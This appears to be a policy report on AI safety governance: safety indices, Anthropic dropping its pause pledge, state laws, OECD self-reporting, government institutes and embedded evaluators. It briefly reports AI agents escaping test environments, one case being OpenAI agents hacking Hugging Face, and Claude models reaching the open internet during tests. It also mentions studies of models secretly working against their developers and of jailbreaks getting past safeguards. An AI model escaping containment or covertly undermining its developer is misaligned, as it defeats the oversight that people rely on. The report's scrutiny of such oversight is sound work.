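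Companies don't pay either non-profit for their ratings, but both non-profits have other interests. The Future of Life Institute received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, whose company xAI it has now given an F. Its campaigning is probably a greater source of bias than its donors. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or declining to deal with it, although the experts decide how much either should count.

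METR relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs them to give it access to their models.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In it, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

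Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It said that rivals would carry on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the pledge, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of its safety goals.

The Future of Life Institute's experts accused the industry of a "moving goalpost", and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants the company to restore the pledge. The index argues that if each developer relaxes its rules whenever a competitor has weaker ones, all of them will end up with weak rules.

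Anthropic is right that its rivals would not have stopped. But a developer is most tempted to release a model too early when a competitor is close behind, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. The company also judges for itself how far ahead it is. The old pledge may have been unrealistic, but outsiders knew what to expect from it and would have noticed if the company had broken it.

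The Seoul text commits a company to halting development of a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold, and it makes no exception for competition. If Anthropic trained a model over its threshold because a rival was about to do the same, it would comply with its own policy but violate this commitment.

Even so, Anthropic has not clearly broken the commitments, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it has. Their introduction allows companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies publicly explain the change and their reasons. The halting clause is in paragraph IV, so it may evolve too, and Anthropic published its reasons. A critic could reply that the duty to manage risks "effectively" is outside those paragraphs and has not changed.

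The ratings barely reflected the change. Anthropic's overall score was 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and 2.66 the following summer. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The experts credited it for detailed definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. These are strengths, but an average can hide the loss of the policy's most important promise. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2, so their study does not score the new policy. By the summer of 2026, the latest version in the METR archive was 3.4.

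According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. These three and Anthropic were among the six companies whose frameworks METR had found to contain both halting conditions. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

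Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others can verify. None defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### Later pledges in China and India

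In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government, published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies. The signatories included Zhipu AI, which had also signed at Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to publish thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop development if they crossed one.

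The Future of Life Institute's experts raised companies' framework grades a little for signing commitments like these, although one dismissed them as "generic". Chinese law adds some firmer duties, requiring providers to remove unlawful content that their models generate, correct the model and report the incident to the authorities. But this rule is mainly about controlling information and was not designed for the catastrophic risks discussed at Seoul.

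At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies also agreed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. Neither commitment filled the gaps in the Seoul pledge or assigned anyone to check compliance with it.

### State laws that require frameworks

When the companies signed at Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. In the United States, such regulation has come at the state level. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as quoted by METR. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it is unlikely to cover a start-up such as Magic.

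New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or on the way. It observes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

Under the Californian law, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. A single fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, compared with a maximum of 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes a Seoul promise legally binding.

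The company still writes the text that the state enforces, so the law gives it a reason to promise less. A statement that the company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to violate, unlike a precise threshold. Developers can also divide their promises between documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Stelling and colleagues assessed the voluntary document because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from that document two months later.

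## Company reports to the OECD under the G7 code of conduct

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a common questionnaire to ask companies how they apply the code, and publishes their answers. By contrast, the companies that signed at Seoul could write their safety frameworks in any form, which makes the frameworks hard to compare.

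G7 leaders agreed on the code on 30 October 2023, five months after their summit in Hiroshima, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The code lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks, watching for weaknesses after release, securing systems, labelling AI-generated content and reporting publicly. In March 2024, G7 ministers gave the OECD the job of finding ways to monitor companies that commit to the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Neither the code nor the framework is legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*.

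### Who may report and what the OECD checks

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Its size, technical ability and safety record make no difference. Both OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea have reported. But the country rule probably excludes some highly capable developers. China is not an OECD member and appears to meet neither of the other conditions, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI may be unable to report.

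Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links in the report work. It does not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but its rules do not specify when it would ask.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire can have their names and logos shown on a web page under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code, though a customer who sees only the logo could easily mistake it for one.

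### The questionnaire

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes.

| Theme | Questions | Example of what companies had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they test whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How they limit access to the weights of unreleased models |
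| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether they publish a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether they train staff in risk policies and disclose incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether users can identify AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | How they invest in research on security, bias and other problems |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether they give priority to projects that support the UN's development goals |

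At the end, the organisation confirmed that its answers were accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how much an outsider can check. When asked how it tests models before they leave development, the company described its red-teaming exercises. It said that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. It also named METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes as outside assessors.

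The named assessors are the easiest part to verify, because each can confirm or deny that it tested a model. The number of testers is harder to verify, because OpenAI cites its own document on GPT-4o, which repeats the company's account without corroborating it. OpenAI's answer also omits how many serious flaws the testers found and whether any of those flaws delayed the launch.

OpenAI's answer on secure test environments contains even less that outsiders can check. The company wrote that it tests some models in environments secured "according to our internal standards", with restricted access, logging and monitoring. It did not publish the standards or mention an outside inspection, so nobody could have judged from the answer whether the environments would contain an agent. Fifteen months later, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This doesn't prove the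 answer false, since OpenAI may have changed its environments in the meantime.

Anthropic answered most of the questions by naming a section of its own website. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, answers the question about how the company classifies risks only with a reference to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub. The hub may contain a good answer, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, so a reader who follows the reference a year later may find text written after the company confirmed that its report was accurate.

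### The first round

Twenty-five organisations had reported by the end of 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies as early supporters. All of them eventually reported as promised, although Amazon's report came out on 31 October, more than six months after the April deadline.

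The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. It also found that some large companies used watermarks or similar technical labels, but few others did. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, adds that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Engagement with civil society was less developed than with universities and governments.

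These findings all depend on the companies' own answers, which nobody compared with what the companies did. As with the White House scores, large firms may have done better partly because they have more staff to document their practices.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more critical. It examined 24 of the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies seldom distinguished practices they already followed from those they only planned, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a practice worked.

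The answers were vague partly because many questions asked whether a company did something without asking how. A company could answer a question about privacy by writing that it had a privacy policy. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less specific information than smaller firms and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to answer in detail.

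### What changed in 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and the form indicates which questions suit each role. Many questions have tick boxes, usually followed by space for an explanation.

Several of the new questions concern severe risks. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks how a company decides that a risk has become unreasonable, and refers to the thresholds promised at Seoul. It asks who can authorize a model's release and what evidence that person needs. It also asks whether a government AI safety institute takes part in testing, an answer the institute can confirm.

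The question about secure testing is much more specific than before. Companies can tick boxes for measures such as isolating the test network from outside access and restricting outbound internet connections, which matter when an agent tries to escape. If every developer ticked the boxes, readers could compare them quickly, though they would be relying on the companies' own accounts. However, the instructions let a company describe its approach "more generally" instead, so a developer with weak isolation can avoid revealing which measures it lacks.

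More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, pledged to use the new form. By 30 November, only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's list. The OECD accepts submissions at any time, but the other organisations missed the 1 September cut-off for its next analysis.

The list showed 35 reports for 2026, ten more than in the first year. Sixteen of the first-year organisations had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The nine that had not included Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. France held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch, which may explain why so many were French.

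The growth came mostly from companies that use AI or build applications with it. Cohere was the only newcomer that had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025, and apparently four did in 2026. Meta and xAI again did not report.

### The case for self-reporting

A questionnaire costs little to run, because the OECD needs no inspectors and does not have to decide which companies are safe enough to take part. Three of the organisations in the first round had fewer than ten employees, and such firms could hardly afford the outside evaluations expected of frontier developers under the EU code. Companies can also report from countries that have no AI law.

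Gaps are easier to see when companies answer the same questions. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House pledges, they could not tell whether a company had failed to act or had not disclosed what it did. If a company answers a question about insider threats with a sentence about its values, readers can see that it avoided the question. Gaps are harder to see when companies answer with links or mark questions as not applicable, as several did in 2025.

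Companies may also benefit from writing the report. According to the OECD, several participants said that writing it had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, since describing the procedure for handling a dangerous model may reveal that nobody has been assigned to carry it out. But this is the participants' own assessment, and organisations that found the exercise useless probably had less reason to say so.

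Business customers could use the reports to compare suppliers, but it is unclear how many do. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and about half knew of the framework but not its details. The researchers suggest that governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding. That would give companies a commercial reason to report, but also a stronger reason to exaggerate unless somebody checked the reports.

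### The case against it

As with the Seoul frameworks, a well-written report does not prove that a company follows good practice. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found. They do not ask the OECD to inspect companies. Small firms could still report without an audit, but readers would know which claims had not been independently checked.

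Companies also choose what to emphasise. Some small firms used their 2025 reports partly as advertising, and a consultancy described how it advises clients. A frontier developer can write at length about its work on education or climate change but only briefly about how it secures its model weights, and both answers count as complete.

According to the OECD, participants strongly opposed ranking the reports because it could penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their objection is reasonable while nobody verifies the answers, since a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that hid it. The objection would be much weaker if the reports were audited. The participants also have an interest in avoiding a ranking, because it would make companies with weak practices look worse than their competitors.

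Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that advised on the reporting framework's design had submitted reports. Companies face no consequence for not reporting, so the developers whose practices most need examining can ignore the questionnaire.

CAIDP, which belongs to a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, welcomed the first reports in June 2025 but argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged G7 governments to turn the principles into enforceable law.

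### Late and false reports

The OECD requires organisations to submit a new report at least every 12 months and may remove those that don't from the brand page. By 30 November 2026, all nine organisations that had not reported again were past that limit, SoftBank by more than seven months. Their old reports were still online, but that doesn't show whether they kept the brand, because the list of reports is also an archive. There is no public sign that the OECD has removed any organisation.

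Several companies that submitted a second report also seem to have been late. OpenAI and Microsoft published their first reports in April 2025, and the OECD assigns their second ones to the third quarter of 2026. The new questionnaire only became available in May, which reasonably excuses some of the delay. The OECD may also hesitate to enforce the deadline strictly because doing so would drive away participants it is trying to attract.

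An organisation can also lose its listing if it ignores a request for more information, turns out to be based in an ineligible country, knowingly gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The OECD does not check for such contradictions itself. If a developer reported that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one without outside testing, the OECD would have to learn of this from an employee, a journalist or a rival. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeats the grounds for delisting but does not name anyone to investigate accusations or set out a procedure for making them.

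If the OECD confirmed the accusation, it could delist the developer but not fine it or stop it from selling the model. If the developer had made a vaguer promise in its report, to use outside experts only "where appropriate", it would have been protected even from delisting. As under the White House accord, the greater risk may be an accusation of deceiving customers.

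## Government AI institutes and outside evaluators

The OECD publishes what companies write about their safety work without testing their models, but several governments have set up institutes that do test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of these institutes in Seoul.

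Only governments belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, lists the first ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Companies deal with each institute separately, usually through an agreement that lets it test their models.

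### The network and a proposal to admit companies

The network has no power over companies. Its founding statement suggests that members coordinate research, share information and develop tests together. Their first joint trial, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so they did not need the developer's permission. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

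*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy before the network's members first met, suggested that companies could join as observers. Only countries with established institutes would have votes, and observers would have no formal part in decisions. An observer might join a working group on one project, such as a standard way of testing models for dangerous abilities, but would not necessarily be allowed into a group that set the network's priorities. A collaboration that went badly would end with the project, and members could take that into account before inviting the company again.

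Adan and colleagues would also require companies to show that they take safety seriously, at a minimum by complying with the pledges made at the White House and Seoul. That would give companies a reason to keep promises they can otherwise break without penalty. But someone would have to judge which companies had kept them, and the network has no staff for this. It is easy to see whether a company has a safety framework, but much harder to tell whether it has assessed its risks properly.

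The paper advises against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Secrets could leak from members with weaker security, and companies prefer to choose whom they trust. The network also cannot pressure a developer the way its home government can. This last point is weaker since August 2026, when the EU's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, gained the power to demand access to a model. But that power also gives companies a new reason for caution, because the AI Office could learn of a flaw found in a voluntary test in London and can fine them. There is no public sign that the network has adopted the proposal.

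### How the US consortium chose its members

Companies can join a consortium that the US institute set up to help with its research. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which invited applications in November 2023. Applicants sent a letter describing the expertise, data, products or models they could contribute. NIST did not require them to have a record of safe development.

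The organisations it accepted signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract that lets an agency and an outside organisation share staff, equipment and results. Under the agreement, the agency cannot pay its partner but can keep the partner's trade secrets confidential.

According to CSIS, the consortium had over 200 members in 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as universities and civil society groups. Each was expected to contribute to at least one of nine areas of guidance, among them red-teaming and benchmarks for harmful capabilities. Developers could therefore help design tests that the institute might later use on their models. Standards committees have the same conflict of interest, but here a government agency decides what to publish. Joining the consortium does not oblige a company to hand over a model for testing,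 which requires a separate agreement.

### What a testing agreement provides

In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release, study the models' capabilities and risks, and suggest improvements. OpenAI had a similar partnership with the British institute, according to TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*.

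The two institutes used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The American testers found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could use the results before the release, but the institutes didn't publish their joint report until November, about four weeks after the model went on sale.

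The full terms of the American agreements are not public, so it is unclear who makes the final decision on what is published, or whether Anthropic could have kept the finding about jailbreaks out of the report. It is clearer that a company can refuse a test, since neither institute has the legal power to demand an unreleased model. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is explicitly not legally binding. Even developers that had promised access at Bletchley were slow to provide it.

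CSIS compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. The agency can buy cars from a dealer, so the comparison works well for models on the market, but an institute can get an unreleased model only from its developer.

American developers could also have their models tested without involving the government directly. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale could test developers' models with methods it had developed jointly with the institute, and developers could then choose whether to share the results with the government. This saves the government the cost of testing every model itself. It also lets a company share good results and withhold bad ones.

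The Trump administration has not published its 2026 framework for examining frontier models before release, so outsiders cannot tell how much it changed the access companies give. In Britain, access still depends on the developer's consent. The two leading American developers made a larger change that year by promising to let private evaluators work inside their offices.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

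On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, including "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Embedded evaluators can watch training, read internal records and ask staff to explain their decisions, whereas an ordinary evaluator might test a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

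According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Its main weakness is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while AI developers choose their own evaluators.

By the end of November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

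| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic and the public, with redactions |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture, at Anthropic | Model behaviour and safeguards | Still limited | Anthropic; limited publication rights |
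| SecureBio, working with Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees | OpenAI and the public, in two reports with possible redactions |
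| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A report is to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site, with approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

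None of the announced arrangements appears to make the evaluators answerable to a regulator.

#### Anthropic's terms

METR has the widest access. Its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text.

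Most other evaluators will have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, which includes SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says new evaluators first need to learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. This is understandable for a first evaluation, but it means an evaluator has to satisfy the company before it can publish freely.

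The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it would help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

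Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, which is better than an unmarked deletion, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot. Critics soon compared it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied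 that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed in October. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and its assessors described these limits in their own announcements.

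The rule on interviews could matter most. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo has to find the gap in the records it can see. If it can't, it may report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block evidence against itself that Apollo can't establish independently.

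Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. On the published terms, he is right about the shortfall, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. He also welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study. Apollo, for example, will check whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developer and whether the models have tried to do so inside the company. Outsiders could hardly investigate either question without training data and internal records.

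Employees may hesitate to help outside evaluators even when the rules allow it. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is true, the dispute may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

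### What evaluators stand to lose

Evaluators have their own conflicts of interest, and payment is the most obvious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard because it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it tokens, the units in which they measure usage.

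Faculty's position is more awkward. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may pass a test of financial dependence, but it would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing a business partner. An open letter from evaluators asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out this arrangement.

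An evaluator's independence can also depend on who owns it or might buy it. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which the US institute had presented as an independent evaluator months before. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's refusal is a sign of independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

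Dependence on future access affects even evaluators who take no money. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

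An evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding and keep its access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access later that year. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single company that badly wanted a credible evaluator at the time.

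People also move between developers, evaluators and governments. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI, then founded the organisation from which METR later split off, and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Someone with that experience knows where a developer's weak points are likely to be. But an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Long waiting periods before people could move would protect independence better, but would also discourage some of the few people able to do this work.

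Confidentiality terms can directly prevent an evaluator from publishing its findings. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. It also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October. Weeks earlier, Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic said the Reuters account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

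### Safeguards and the Illinois audit law

In the evaluators' open letter, more than 200 researchers ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic meet much of the first two requests, but Anthropic keeps the power to redact. Apollo has obtained a useful promise from OpenAI not to ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. A neutral person could make such promises easier to trust by reading the redacted and unredacted versions of a report and ruling on disputed redactions. OpenAI's rules include a section on dispute resolution, but neither company has announced that an outsider will make the final decision.

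Publication delays also need limits. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy the same day. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

Some safeguards protect the developer from the evaluator. The companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Observation could prevent leaks, but an employee might speak less freely with a colleague watching. Evaluators still need some supervision, because Claude models reached the open internet that year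 during tests run with an outside partner.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation. The company has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This avoids direct payment from the developer, but it limits the work to what donors will support and leaves the developer in charge of access.

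Illinois takes a different approach with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Developers covered by the law will not be able to drop a critical auditor without hiring another. The steady demand should also make it easier for auditors to stay in business. But requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, they can still look for a lenient one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

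An annual audit may also reveal less than an embedded team. An auditor who arrives in December has to reconstruct a decision made in March from the company's records, whereas an embedded evaluator could have attended the meeting where it was made. But an embedded evaluator depends on the company's invitation, which can lapse. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks. The Illinois law will not require any audit until 2028.

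## Whether exclusion works when a few companies hold the most capable models

The bodies that AI companies join could threaten to expel a company or remove its name from a list. There is no public case of a standards committee, industry forum or pledge doing this to a leading AI developer over safety. How much a developer would fear it depends partly on whether the body could manage without that developer.

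### How concentrated the frontier is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Such small differences mean little, because the margin of error for a single model is several points. In May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

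No model stays in the lead for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The leading model has always been American, however. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

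| What was compared with the best closed models | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

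Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September, so this method puts it three months behind, regardless of how much the leading model has improved since. The method also leaves out unreleased models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates that the Chinese developers could fall nine months behind. It cites another index from late November, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, although a recent change in that index's method accounts for part of the difference.

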